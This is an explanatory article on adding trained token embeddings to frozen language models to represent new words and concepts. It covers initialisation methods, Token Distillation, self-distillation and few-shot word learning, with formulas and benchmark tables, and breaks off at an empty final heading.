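# Adding new token embeddings to a frozen language model to represent unseen entities and words

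## What does it mean to add a token to a frozen language model?

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. It processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and its developers fix the list of tokens, called the vocabulary, before the main training starts. Adding a token means extending that list afterwards. The new token gets its own vector of a few thousand numbers, and training adjusts only those numbers. The model is called frozen because its existing numbers don't change.

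The method takes little compute and mostly leaves the model's other behaviour unchanged. It is also an unusually clean experiment, because if a frozen model uses a new word sensibly, the meaning must come from the new vector, what the old layers could already do, or both, though it is rarely obvious which.

### From text to prediction

Most current models get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts from single characters, counts neighbouring pairs across a collection of documents, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size (University of Washington, *Tokenization* slides, 2026). Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay in pieces called subtokens. For example, GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, splits "Frodo" into "F", "ro" and "do" (Hewitt, 2021, *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained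 Language Models*).

The model then looks up each token in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. This row is the token's input embedding, and it is the same whatever the surrounding text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". The table gives "it" one fixed vector, and the network must then use information from other positions to work out that "it" is the chicken and not the road.

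It does so in a stack of blocks, often between 12 and 96 of them. Each block has an attention layer, which adds to the vector at each position a weighted sum of information from that position and earlier ones, and a feed-forward layer, which then processes each position separately. Both layers add their result to the vector already there and do not replace it. Writing $h^{i}$ for the vector at one position after $i$ blocks, and $F^{i}$ for what the next block contributes,

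$$h^{i+1} = h^{i} + F^{i}(h^{i}),$$

where $h^{0}$ is the input embedding and $F^{i}$ also draws on the earlier positions. So a new embedding enters at the bottom, and everything above it, the downstream layers, works on whatever it contains.

At the top the model needs a second vector for every token, the output embedding. It takes the dot product of the final vector $h$ with each output embedding $u_v$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

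$$p(v \mid x) = \frac{\exp(h \cdot u_v)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{j} \exp(h \cdot u_j).$$

Some models store input and output embeddings in separate tables, while others use one table for both, which is called weight tying. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish et al., 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 models share one table up to 4 billion parameters and use two from 8 billion upwards. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3, which researchers often use for work on new tokens, also share one table.

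Using one embedding table for both input and output is a compromise that favors the output side. Lopardo and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo-1B, one with a shared table and one with separate tables. After they aligned the tables with a linear map, the shared table had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 to the separate output table and only 0.53 to the separate input table. In a model with a shared table, training a new token's row for use as input also changes how likely the model is to output that token.

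### Training one row

In *Memory as a Markov Matrix*, for example, Pethkar, Xiong and colleagues (2026) taught a new multiplication sign, written here as ◇, to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with about 3 billion parameters.

The new token first needs a row in the embedding table. This usually means adding one, but Llama comes with some spare rows, and the experimenters used one of them.

The row then needs starting values, which can be random or copied from an existing word's embedding. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, started from neutral words such as "accurate" and "single", so that the starting values would not give away the intended meaning. For a word that the model already splits into subtokens, Smith, Dakhran and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs*, averaged the subtokens'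 embeddings, because a sum would grow in magnitude with each extra subtoken.

The ◇ row is then trained on texts that contain the token. These were lines such as "20 ◇ 26 =" with the answer "520". The model reads the line and assigns a probability to the correct answer, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The training program works backwards from the loss through every block, computing how a small change in each number of the ◇ row would alter the prediction. This calculation uses the frozen weights, because they determine the effect of any change, but the program does not update them. It moves the ◇ row a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then goes on to the next batch of examples.

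This is embedding-only tuning. With $w$ for the new token, $e_w$ for its embedding, $\theta$ for all the old parameters and $D$ for a set of prompts $x$ that contain $w$, each with a desired continuation $y$, the objective is

$$e_w^{*} = \arg\min_{e_w} \; -\sum_{(x,y) \in D} \; \sum_{t} \log p_{\theta,\, e_w}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \theta \text{ fixed.}$$

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) keeps this method but changes the loss. It pairs each prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer and trains the vector so that the model favours the preferred one. *Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026) allows several vectors for one skill.

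Adding a token means training very few numbers. A model the size of Llama 3 8B uses 4,096 numbers per token, according to *Tokenizers*, a university course text. That is about one two-millionth of the model's 8 billion parameters. At two bytes per number, the new token takes up 8 kilobytes and the model 16 gigabytes.

In the multiplication experiment, training only the vector's 3,072 numbers on 1,000 examples raised the model's accuracy on ◇ problems from 4.8% to 81.4%. Pethkar and colleagues also ran ordinary fine-tuning, which updates every weight, on the same examples. It reached 77.2% on ◇, but accuracy on addition fell from 100% to zero, whereas it stayed at 100% with the new vector. The fine-tuned model answered about three-quarters of the addition problems with the product instead of the sum.

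### When nothing else changes

Adding tokens has remained in use because it doesn't affect prompts that leave the new token out. The model never looks up the new embedding row for these prompts, so it does the same calculation and gives the same output as before. This holds however badly the row is trained, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim count it among the method's main merits.

The argument covers reading, though. If the model may also write the new token, then the token has an output embedding, and its score joins the sum $Z$ for every prediction, including predictions on texts where the token never occurs. Hewitt (2021) worked out the effect, which comes to this: if $p'$ is the model's distribution after the addition,

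$$p'(v \mid x) = p(v \mid x)\,\bigl(1 - p'(w \mid x)\bigr)$$

for every old token $v$. The old tokens keep their order relative to one another, but each gives up the same fraction of its probability to the newcomer.

That fraction can be close to 1. Hewitt added "Aragorn", "Frodo" and "Lothlorien" to the small version of GPT-2, left their vectors at the software's default of small random numbers, and prompted the model with "Dogs are great because they are". It generated "Aragorn" four times, then "Frodo", then "Aragorn" again. The model gave all its old tokens large negative scores, while the new tokens' vectors were close to zero and so produced higher scores, also close to zero. The large version of GPT-2 did not have this problem. Starting the new token's vector at the average of all existing embeddings prevents it. With $n$ old tokens, the new one then gets a probability of at most $1/(n+1)$,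 or about one in 50,000 for GPT-2. This bound applies only before training, which can raise the probability above it.

A cruder remedy is to prevent the model from ever writing the new token. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues do this, which makes the guarantee exact again, but the model can then only read the new word, not use it. The theory in *Memory as a Markov Matrix* similarly assumes that an old token never leads to a new one. Its experiments do not enforce this assumption, and their no-change result holds closely but not always exactly. When Pethkar and colleagues added Spanish and German tokens to the model Qwen2.5-3B, its loss on English text fell slightly, by 0.04 and 0.08. They suggest that learning a related language may help with English, but it is more likely that some of the new tokens also appeared in the English test text. The layers that process English had not changed, and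 competition from new output embeddings can only raise the loss on text without new tokens.

All of this assumes that the frozen weights, including the old embeddings, stay unchanged during training. In *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B*, Benki, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) set the gradients of the old embedding rows to zero, but their optimizer also applied weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step whether or not it has a gradient. Over 8,000 steps, the old rows drifted by about 4%. The training loss looked normal, but the model's English scores dropped to nearly the level of guessing. The team fixed this by saving the old rows before each step and restoring them afterwards.

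Smith and colleagues trained the old embedding rows along with the new ones, in a model with one shared table, to see whether this would help the new rows fit in. The model scored 61.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, whether they trained all the rows or only the new ones. On HumanEval+, which asks for working code, it scored 43.9 with only the new rows trained and 1.8 with all of them trained, so a multiple-choice test alone would not have revealed the damage. Their explanation, which they did not test directly, is that the old rows already match the frozen layers and lose that match as soon as they change.

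### Words and soft prompts

A trained vector at the input of a frozen model doesn't have to represent a word. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) places a few trained vectors, called a soft prompt, in front of every input for a given task. For the largest model tested, which has 11 billion parameters, a soft prompt of five vectors has 20,480. That model did well even with a single vector, while most of the smaller ones needed more.

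A soft prompt works by the same mechanics as a new token but is used differently, since it belongs to a task and sits at the front of every input. A neologism, a new token whose trained embedding stands for a concept, can go wherever a word could, and the user decides when to write it and what to combine it with. Training has to prepare it for this use. Berthon and colleagues argue that every training example should require the one skill the token stands for, mixed with varied other skills, so that the vector does not absorb the particulars of one task. In practice the difference can be small. A token that has only ever appeared in "Give me a ◇ answer" may be little more than a soft prompt placed mid-sentence, until someone tries it in another kind of sentence.

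### Three jobs for a new token

Researchers add tokens for quite different purposes, and success at one is weak evidence about the others.

Often the aim is just to represent words with fewer tokens. Benki and colleagues added 32,000 tokens for eight Indian languages and cut the average word from 3.55 tokens to 2.18. The model could already process such words in pieces, with varying success. The new vector has to replace whatever the layers used to compute from those pieces.

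A second purpose is to name something that the model can already represent but has no single word for, such as a style of answer. The multiplication sign ◇ is another example, since the model could multiply before anyone trained it. The model solved between 58% and 65% of the problems with existing wordings such as "×" or "times", and 81.4% with ◇. Pethkar and colleagues take this to suggest that the vector blends several existing expressions for multiplication. They may be right, but combining the answers from the four wordings they tried gave only 73.2%. Some of the gain may come from fitting the vector to one narrow question format, much as one would fit a soft prompt.

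The third purpose is to introduce something the model does not know, such as a person who became famous after its training ended or a newly approved drug. The layers hold no facts about it for the vector to point to, so the vector would have to carry the facts itself, in a form the layers can turn into words. Whether they can do so depends on readout, which is how downstream layers use the information present in a vector. Drawing on earlier studies of soft prompts, Berthon and colleagues informally propose that a model can learn a new task this way only if its frozen weights already contain the circuits the task needs.

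Giving a known concept a new name is easy to mistake for teaching a model a new concept. In another of their experiments, Pethkar and colleagues taught models 100 made-up words from sentences like "The fiber in glor helps regulate blood zorp levels". The original sentence had "broccoli" and "sugar" in those places, so a vector for "glor" close to the one for "broccoli" would do very well, even if the model learned nothing about a new vegetable. A new concept has no existing word whose vector it can match, and the layers above were trained before its token was added. How much can those layers use such a vector?

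## Can one new vector replace a word the model already spells in pieces?

The easiest word to represent with a new token is one the model already handles well as several tokens. For example, a tokenizer may split "palatable" into "pal", "at" and "able", whose separate embeddings have little to do with food.

The average of the three rows, the obvious candidate for the new vector, loses the order of the pieces and can't contain a meaning that none of them had. In *Token Distillation*, Dobler, Elliott and de Melo (2025) use this example to argue that the model's layers construct most of such a word's meaning while processing the pieces, so that meaning isn't in the embedding table.

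### How the layers assemble a word

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether Llama2-7B, a model with 32 blocks, forms a representation of a whole word when it reads the word in pieces. They took words that have their own token, such as "cats", and split them into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". After each block, they compared the hidden state (the vector) at the last piece with every input embedding in the vocabulary. Around the 15th block, the closest embedding was that of the whole word more than 80% of the time.

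A word like "palatable" has no embedding of its own to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues tested such words differently. They took the hidden state at the word's last piece, inserted it into the input of a new prompt, and asked the model to repeat the word in that position. With hidden states from blocks 5 to 7, the model wrote out the right word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input during training. This is good evidence that a frozen model can read a whole word from one vector. For 22.6% of the words, no block's hidden state worked. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model may have no unified representation of these words, but a vector from the middle of the network may also just be a poor fit for the input.

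The model assembles the word in two steps. Attention first brings information from the earlier pieces to the last one, mostly in the first two or three blocks. Feed-forward layers then turn the combination into something close to the whole word. When Kaplan and colleagues deleted the few feed-forward updates that resembled the whole word, in about 5% of the layers, they could recover it only 18% of the time, down from 85%. Deleting the same number of random updates made almost no difference.

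*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) separated the two steps by swapping parts of the computation between words. The model assembles "po" + "or" well but "err" + "or" badly, and only the first piece differs. Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output of the second block from the "poor" run into the "error" run. Over thousands of pairs that differ only in their first piece, this moved the result 53% of the way towards the word the output was copied from. For pairs that share their first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", copying the attention output moved the result only 1% of the way, while copying the feed-forward output moved it 53%. The same pattern held in all twelve models tested, and even words cut into six pieces needed only about the first fifth of Llama2-7B's layers to be assembled.

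The model can fail to assemble even ordinary words from their pieces. When it read "advanced" as "advance" + "d", it predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

Busigin and Pinter used only words that had their own token, and split them into pieces for the experiment. The model probably treats words that the tokenizer itself splits, such as "palatable", in the same way, but this is still an open question. The repetition test worked on such words, and *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) finds, from the weights alone, that early attention favours tokens that are both nearby and related.

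### Choosing the vector

Averaging the pieces' vectors ignores all of these mechanisms, but the average is a decent place to start training. *Beyond Initialization Loss* (Joshi, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 ways to set the starting vectors for 25,600 Hindi tokens in an Nvidia model. Averages of the subtokens beat both the average of the whole vocabulary and more elaborate methods that use a second model to find similar words. The best variant matched the loss of the whole-vocabulary average in less than a sixth of the training steps. Every comparison involved continued pre-training, however, so the results show how much the starting vectors help training, not how well a frozen model can use them. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* also treats the average as a sensible starting point, but doesn't claim that the model represents the word this way. The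 paper adds that the elaborate methods came mainly from work on replacing a whole vocabulary, where a new token may not split neatly into old ones.

Another option is to build the new embeddings from the model's internal representation of the whole word. Kaplan and colleagues took the hidden state from the earliest block at which the repetition test succeeded and used linear maps fitted on the existing vocabulary to convert it into an input and an output embedding. They then adjusted these embeddings in a short training run with the model frozen. On Arabic Wikipedia text, Llama2-7B predicted 53.2% of tokens correctly with the new vocabulary, against 53.5% with the original one. With averaged subtokens in place of the hidden states, accuracy was 21.1%.

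The advantage depends on the language. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison in fourteen languages, tuning only embeddings. Vectors from hidden states did best for most languages in non-Latin scripts, where tokenizers tend to cut words into many small fragments, while the plain average did best for languages in the Latin script. The hidden-state vectors did badly in languages that the model doesn't officially support, presumably because the model had no well-formed words to extract.

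A third approach is to train a separate network that predicts embeddings for new tokens. ZeTT, the best-known example, produces about 2,600 vectors in under a minute, but training the network required 3.2 billion tokens of text.

Finally, one can train the vector directly by embedding-only tuning on next-token prediction, as was done for the multiplication sign ◇. Dobler and colleagues point out a weakness of this method. Suppose the new token stands for "Messi" and the training sentence says that Messi is a football player. A vector for any footballer would predict the rest of that sentence just as well, so training on it does not make the vector specific to Messi.

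### Token Distillation

Token Distillation replaces this training signal with a richer one. The frozen model processes each sentence twice, once with the word in its old pieces and once with the new token. Training adjusts the new vector until the second pass produces the same hidden states as the first on the tokens that follow the word.

The two readings have different lengths, so the method has to match up positions. In "a palatable meal", "meal" is the fifth token in the first reading and the third in the second, and the loss compares the hidden states at those two places. With $s$ for the sentence in old tokens, $s'$ for the same sentence with the new token $w$, $M_s$ for the matched positions after the word, and $H^{(l)}$ for the hidden states after block $l$, the objective is

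$$e_w^{*} = \arg\min_{e_w} \; \mathbb{E}_{s} \left[ \frac{1}{|M_s|} \sum_{(i,j) \in M_s} \left\lVert H^{(l)}_{e_w}(s')_i - H^{(l)}(s)_j \right\rVert_2^2 \right].$$

For "Messi", this helps because the hidden states from the original sentence contain some information about that player, which the new vector has to reproduce.

Dobler and colleagues match the last block by default, to avoid missing anything that happens late in the network. When they varied the block in Llama3-8B-Instruct, results were already good after the fourth block and declined slightly towards the last. This fits the evidence that the model assembles words early.

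Their main experiment added about 2,600 medical words, such as "pruritus" and "haloperidol", to eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and OLMo families. They started each vector at the average of the word's subtoken vectors and trained it on at most 25 snippets of 50 tokens from PubMed, a database of biomedical articles. Training the whole set took about 8 to 12 minutes on one GPU. They tested the models on multiple-choice medical questions and asked them to define the new words. A larger Llama model judged whether each definition was correct. They ran similar tests with about 11,600 French words and with multi-word tokens such as "spill the beans".

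The scores below are averages in per cent, over four models for the French questions and eight for the rest.

| How the model reads the words | Medical questions | French questions | Correct definitions, medical words | Correct definitions, multi-word tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pieces | 66.5 | 73.2 | 95.8 | 90.0 |
| Random vector | 57.5 | 52.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Subtoken average | 60.8 | 61.5 | 18.6 | 6.7 |
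| Next-token prediction | 63.0 | 70.8 | 59.4 | 54.1 |
| Token Distillation | 64.6 | 72.9 | 74.4 | 64.6 |

The definitions are much more informative than the exam questions. A model with random vectors for thousands of medical words loses only nine points on the medical exam, because it can still read the rest of each question, but it can define almost none of those words. Averaging the subtoken vectors also gives a respectable exam score, but fewer than one in five of the resulting definitions are correct.

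One model, Llama3.2-3B, pulls down Token Distillation's 74.4% average. It got no definitions right, while the other seven models averaged 85%. Llama3.2-3B uses a single table for input and output embeddings, and the loss doesn't limit a vector's length. One new vector grew so long that the model constantly generated its token. The instruction-tuned version also uses a single table but did not have this problem. Adding a scaled-down next-token loss mostly fixed the problem and raised the average to 83.3%.

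ZeTT was the strongest competitor, but it has ready-made networks for only three of the eight models. On those three, it averaged 74% correct definitions of medical words, compared with 84% for Token Distillation. With multi-word tokens, it fell to 23%, compared with 67% for Token Distillation. Dobler and colleagues also tried the hidden-state method of Kaplan and colleagues, which scored 62.5% on the medical questions. That score is inflated because up to 40% of the words failed the repetition test, and the models kept reading those words in pieces.

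Token Distillation runs the model an extra time on every sentence, so some of its lead over next-token prediction could come from extra computation. To check this, the researchers gave both methods a second pass over the data. Next-token prediction stayed at 63.0% on the medical questions, while Token Distillation rose from 64.6% to 65.4%. The lead therefore seems to come from the better training signal.

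The method has trouble with short, ambiguous fragments such as "ed" and "fer", which serve different functions in different words. Even for whole words, the new vector doesn't fully replace the pieces. The best variant gives wrong definitions for about 17% of the medical words, compared with 4% for the original pieces.

### Matching predictions instead of hidden states

Linder (2025), in *Vocabulary expansion through optimal initialization*, a master's thesis from KTH in Stockholm, also has the model read each text twice but compares its predictions, not its hidden states. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

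$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

where $P$ is the model's distribution over the next token when it reads the old pieces, $Q$ is its distribution when it reads the new token, and $v$ runs over the old vocabulary only. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it is large when $Q$ gives little probability to a token that is likely under $P$. Since the original model acts as the teacher for its own extended version, this is called self-distillation.

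Linder added 800 programming tokens, such as "numpy", to DeepSeek Coder 7B, a model for writing code, and trained it in three stages:

1. The first stage trains only the new vectors, the input embeddings on the divergence and the output embeddings on next-token prediction. All the original weights stay frozen.
2. The second stage trains the whole input and output tables, including the rows of old tokens. The attention and feed-forward layers stay frozen, but the model as a whole no longer is.
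3. The third stage fine-tunes the layers themselves, either with LoRA, which adds small trained matrices to them, or by updating all their weights.

The benchmark scores were measured only after the third stage, so they are weak evidence of what a frozen model can do with the new vectors. With LoRA, the self-distilled model solved 556 of 1,951 programming tasks. A model that used next-token prediction for the input embeddings, from the same starting values, solved 461, and the original model solved 508. Linder calls the improvement over the original model statistically significant, but the thesis gives a p-value of 0.084, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The result also depends heavily on the set-up. Self-distillation from random starting values did worst, with 443 tasks, and with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, self-distillation and next-token prediction each solved 486.

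Dobler and colleagues provide a better comparison for the frozen case. They also tried a Kullback–Leibler loss, which scored 64.5% on the medical questions, practically the same as the 64.6% for hidden states. The choice of measure makes little difference as long as the original model serves as the teacher.

Linder describes one error from the frozen stage. The old tokenizer splits "fibonacci" into "fib", "ona" and "cci". When the prompt asked for a Python function for the Fibonacci sequence, the model wrote the new token for the whole word and then continued with the old pieces "ona" and "cci", which gave "fibonaccionacci". Linder attributes this to layers that had only ever processed the word in pieces. The loss probably contributed too, because it also pushes the prediction after the new token towards the old prediction after "fib", which was "ona". The vector trained by next-token prediction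 did not cause this error.

### Where the meaning comes from

When a new token for "haloperidol" lets a frozen model define the drug, the token's vector need not contain the definition. The model's layers could already produce the definition from the old pieces, and the new vector only has to make them produce it again.

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Dobler and colleagues had each model write its own snippets containing the new words, then trained the vectors on those snippets. Only the choice of words came from outside the model. The models averaged 64.3% on the medical questions with these vectors, compared with 64.6% with vectors trained on snippets from PubMed.

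The method is also limited by what the original model knows. It aims to match that model's behaviour, so even a perfect result would only reproduce what the model already did. Dobler and colleagues say the method is generally no use for a word the original model can't process in a meaningful way. The poor results Mehta and colleagues got in unsupported languages are consistent with this.

So even an excellent score here is no evidence that a vector can supply new knowledge. If the model has never learned a word's meaning, it has no earlier interpretation for the new vector to reproduce, and averaging the embeddings of the word's pieces is not useful. Training can still start from the average embedding of the surrounding words.

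## Can a frozen model learn an invented word from a few sentences?

The meaning of an invented word has to come from the sentences it appears in. People are good at working it out. Someone reading about the "vorpal sword" in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky" takes "vorpal" to be an adjective, and probably a favorable one. Small neural networks with frozen weights could do something similar more than thirty years ago.

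### The sparrow and the penguin

David Rumelhart and Peter Todd (1993) used a network that answered questions about eight living things: two trees, two flowers, two birds and two fish. Its input was an item and one of four relations. For "canary" and "can", the correct output was "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". Each item had its own input unit. *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems* (McClelland, 2013) describes a version of the network in which eight weights connected each item's unit to the first hidden layer and served as the item's embedding.

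Rumelhart and Todd added a sparrow to a trained network by freezing the existing weights and using gradient descent to fit only the parameters specific to the new item. They trained it on a single fact, that a sparrow is a bird. Afterwards the network also attributed wings, feathers and the ability to fly to the sparrow, traits shared by the two birds it already knew, the robin and the canary. It gave weaker support to traits that only one of them had, such as singing. The new parameters only had to place the sparrow near the other two birds, and the frozen weights supplied the other traits.

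This works because a sparrow is an ordinary bird. McClelland later compared ordinary and unusual new items in the same network, this time letting the shared weights change too. The network learned a cardinal or a trout quickly, with little damage to what it already knew. Learning a penguin, which swims and doesn't fly, took many more presentations and made the network's answers about related items worse. Freezing the shared weights prevents this damage, but then the penguin's own few weights have to express a combination of traits that the rest of the network was never trained on.

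### Ten sentences of newspaper text

In *One-Shot and Few-Shot Learning of Word Embeddings*, Lampinen and McClelland (2017) applied Rumelhart and Todd's idea to words. Their language model was a recurrent network, a pre-transformer design that processes text one word at a time while keeping a running summary. It had two layers of 1,500 units and separate tables for input and output embeddings.

Lampinen and McClelland used the Penn Treebank, a collection of more than 40,000 sentences. They picked a word that occurred 20 times, removed the sentences containing it, and trained the model on the rest. They then froze the model, trained only the word's two embeddings on between one and ten of the removed sentences, and tested the result on ten others. For each number of training sentences they did ten runs with different selections, so each word took 100 runs.

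They tried three starting vectors:

- the embedding of a token that was in the vocabulary but never occurred in training;
- a vector of zeros;
- the average of the embeddings of the other words in the sentence.

Other researchers had proposed the last of these as a finished embedding, so it also served as a baseline without further training. A second baseline was a model whose training data included the ten training sentences from the beginning.

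The measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right).$$

A perplexity of 100 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words.

For the first four words tested ("bonuses", "explained", "marketers" and "strategist"), the best method was to start the new embedding at the average of the surrounding words' embeddings and then train it. The starting point mattered a great deal with one training sentence and hardly at all with ten. For three of the four words, this method scored better than the model trained with the word from the beginning, but partly because every test sentence contains the new word, which favours a model that predicts it too often.

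The same bias also raised perplexity on ordinary text by up to 1%, even though every old weight was frozen. The new word's output embedding competes for probability at every position, and after training only on sentences containing "rice", the model gave "rice" too much probability everywhere. Lampinen and McClelland countered this with replay, mixing 100 old sentences without the word into the training data. This cut the rise in perplexity to at most 0.06%. The new embeddings still lowered perplexity on test sentences containing the new word by up to 33%, about 10 percentage points more than the plain average did.

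A repeat of the experiment used 100 more words, all removed from a single model's training text. Training the embeddings never did worse than the plain average, and its mean improvement was 11 percentage points larger. It also did about as well as full training with all the words, and the difference was not significant.

### Predicting the word and predicting from the word

These results may be weaker evidence than they look that a frozen model can learn a word from ten sentences, because a model can improve on such sentences in two ways. It can get better at predicting when the word will come, which depends on the output embedding, or at predicting what follows the word, which depends on the input embedding. A person who knows only that "strategist" often follows "investment" has learned when to expect the word but not much about what follows it.

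Lampinen and McClelland tested the effects of the input and output embeddings separately by training one at a time. With one training sentence, the input embedding alone gave almost no improvement, and training both was no better than training the output embedding alone. With ten sentences, the input embedding helped, but much less than the output embedding.

The mathematics of training makes this unsurprising. Take a position where the model's final state is $h$ and the correct next token is $y$. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the output embedding $u_w$ of the new word $w$ by

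$$\Delta u_w = \eta\,\bigl(\mathbb{1}[y = w] - p(w \mid x)\bigr)\,h,$$

where the bracket's first term is 1 if the new word really does come next and 0 otherwise. So the vector moves towards the states that precede the word, and away from other states to the extent that the model wrongly expected the word there. No layer stands between the vector and the prediction, and a single sentence is enough to point $u_w$ in a useful direction.

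The input embedding $e_w$ can only act through the frozen layers. Its update is

$$\Delta e_w = \eta \sum_{t} J_t^{\top}\, \nabla_{h_t} \log p(y_t \mid h_t), \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial e_w},$$

where $t$ runs over the predictions made once the model has read the word. The matrix $J_t$ records how much the frozen layers let a change in the embedding affect the state at position $t$. If they pass on little, or pass it on in a form that doesn't bear on the next word, no training of $e_w$ can make up for it.

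Using perplexity as the measure also favours the output side. In the tests with replay, training raised the new word's average log-probability, at the places where it was correct, from −9.16 with the plain average to −6.20, which is a rise in probability from about 0.01% to 0.2%. In a 20-word sentence, this change alone would lower perplexity by about 14%. That is roughly the whole advantage of the trained embeddings over the plain average, so predictions for the other 19 words need not have improved.

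Lampinen and McClelland offer three reasons for the input embedding's weak performance. First, much of what a word implies about its context is already clear from the other words. Second, the training sentences appeared without the sentences around them, so there was little context to predict. Third, passing information about the new word up through the network might require changes to the middle layers, which were frozen. They did not test which of these mattered. The third matters most for any method that freezes the model, because more or better sentences would not solve it.

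They also compared the trained output embeddings with those the same words got in full training. The two predicted the words about equally well, but their patterns of similarity to the rest of the vocabulary were mostly unrelated. Separate runs of the few-sentence method agreed closely with one another, with an average correlation of 0.97 for ten sentences. The method therefore produces consistent embeddings that differ from those of ordinary training, so resemblance to an ordinary embedding is a poor test of whether a new one works.

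They expected the method to work for words on familiar topics and to fail where the model lacks the background, such as for a German word in a model trained only on English. They also expected it to work better in models that understand more, and theirs understood very little by today's standards.

### A network that produces embeddings

Seven years later, Teehan, Lake and Ren (2024) returned to the problem in *CoLLEGe*, using LLaMA-2 7B, a transformer from Meta. They trained a separate network once, and it then turned example sentences for any new word into an input and an output embedding without running gradient descent for each word.

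The network first replaces the new word in each example sentence with a blank and passes the sentence through RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in blanks. RoBERTa also stays frozen. A trainable attention layer then processes the resulting vectors. The network averages the layer's outputs over each sentence and then over all the sentences, and two linear maps convert the average into the two embeddings for LLaMA.

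For training, Teehan and colleagues took ordinary text and treated an existing word as if it were new. The network got sentences containing the word, and LLaMA then had to predict a different passage in which the new token replaced the word. The loss had four parts:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{ce}}^{+} + L_{\mathrm{ce}}^{-} + L_{\cos} + L_{\mathrm{mse}}.$$

$L_{\mathrm{ce}}^{+}$ is the next-token loss on the passage with the new token, and $L_{\mathrm{ce}}^{-}$ is the same loss on a passage without it. The second passage serves the same purpose as Lampinen and McClelland's replay. In early runs without it, the embeddings became far longer than normal ones, probably because every training passage contained the new token and a long vector made the model predict it. $L_{\cos}$ and $L_{\mathrm{mse}}$ compare LLaMA's final states and its scores with those it produces for the original word. Token Distillation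 later used a similar signal but fitted one vector at a time.

One test used 44 fill-in-the-blank questions from a preparation book for the GRE, an American graduate admission exam. Each answer choice became a new token, which the model had to learn from example sentences alone. Another test used 200 slang terms with example tweets, and the model had to match a definition to one of four terms. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

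| Method | GRE, 1 sentence | GRE, 4 sentences | Slang, 1 tweet | Slang, 4 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 8.1 | 8.1 | 25 | 25 |
| Embedding-only tuning, one step | 6.8 | 6.8 | 32.2 | 34.5 |
| Sum of surrounding words' vectors | 13.6 | 11.4 | 27.0 | 29.0 |
| HiCE, an older embedding network | 11.5 | 16.1 | 34.0 | 32.8 |
| Examples in the prompt | 13.9 | 21.8 | 41.0 | 53.8 |
| CoLLEGe | 35.0 | 44.5 | 49.3 | 60.0 |

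CoLLEGe is clearly ahead, but two of the baselines are weaker than they look. Embedding-only tuning answered three of the 44 GRE questions correctly (6.8%), regardless of which example sentences it used or how many, so the vectors had evidently hardly moved. Teehan and colleagues allowed only one or two steps of gradient descent because more steps made the results worse, whereas Lampinen and McClelland ran 100 passes over their sentences and, in their later tests, used replay to limit the side effects. The table is therefore weak evidence of how well careful tuning would do. The prompt baseline gave the new word a random vector, which may have made the examples harder to use.

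LLaMA got 75% on the GRE questions with the real words in place of new tokens, while CoLLEGe reached only 49.3%, even with four sentences and a definition. Teehan and colleagues report that the embeddings often capture the general kind of thing a word names but miss the details, and that more example sentences don't fully close the gap.

The ablations are puzzling because removing two components together hurt less than removing either one alone. The four-sentence GRE score fell from 44.5% to 35.7% after removing the comparison with the original word, to 33.6% after removing the passages without the new token, and only to 42.2% after removing both. Teehan and colleagues conclude that the two components work well only in combination. The test has just 44 questions, so the ranking of the weaker variants may be due to chance.

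CoLLEGe's definition test bears most directly on the question that Lampinen and McClelland left open. LLaMA had to define 954 words from a dictionary database without any example sentences in its prompt. It read the new token for each word but wrote only existing tokens, so success depended on the input embedding. CoLLEGe produced an embedding for "willies" from one sentence about a creaking attic door, and LLaMA defined the word as a feeling of unease caused by anxiety or fear. It defined "acupressure" as a substance that heals or soothes part of the body, which is wrong but a fair guess from a sentence about a therapist and a migraine. On average, LLaMA's definitions were closer to the correct ones when it used CoLLEGe's embeddings than when it had the examples in its prompt.

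So a modern model can use a new vector even when its middle layers are frozen. But "willies" and "acupressure" are old words that LLaMA had most likely learned already, so the vector only had to lead the model to an existing meaning, as the sparrow's weights led to "bird". The slang is a better test because many of the tweets date from 2022 and 2023, but matching a definition to one of four terms requires only a rough idea of what each term means.

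### One placeholder for every new word

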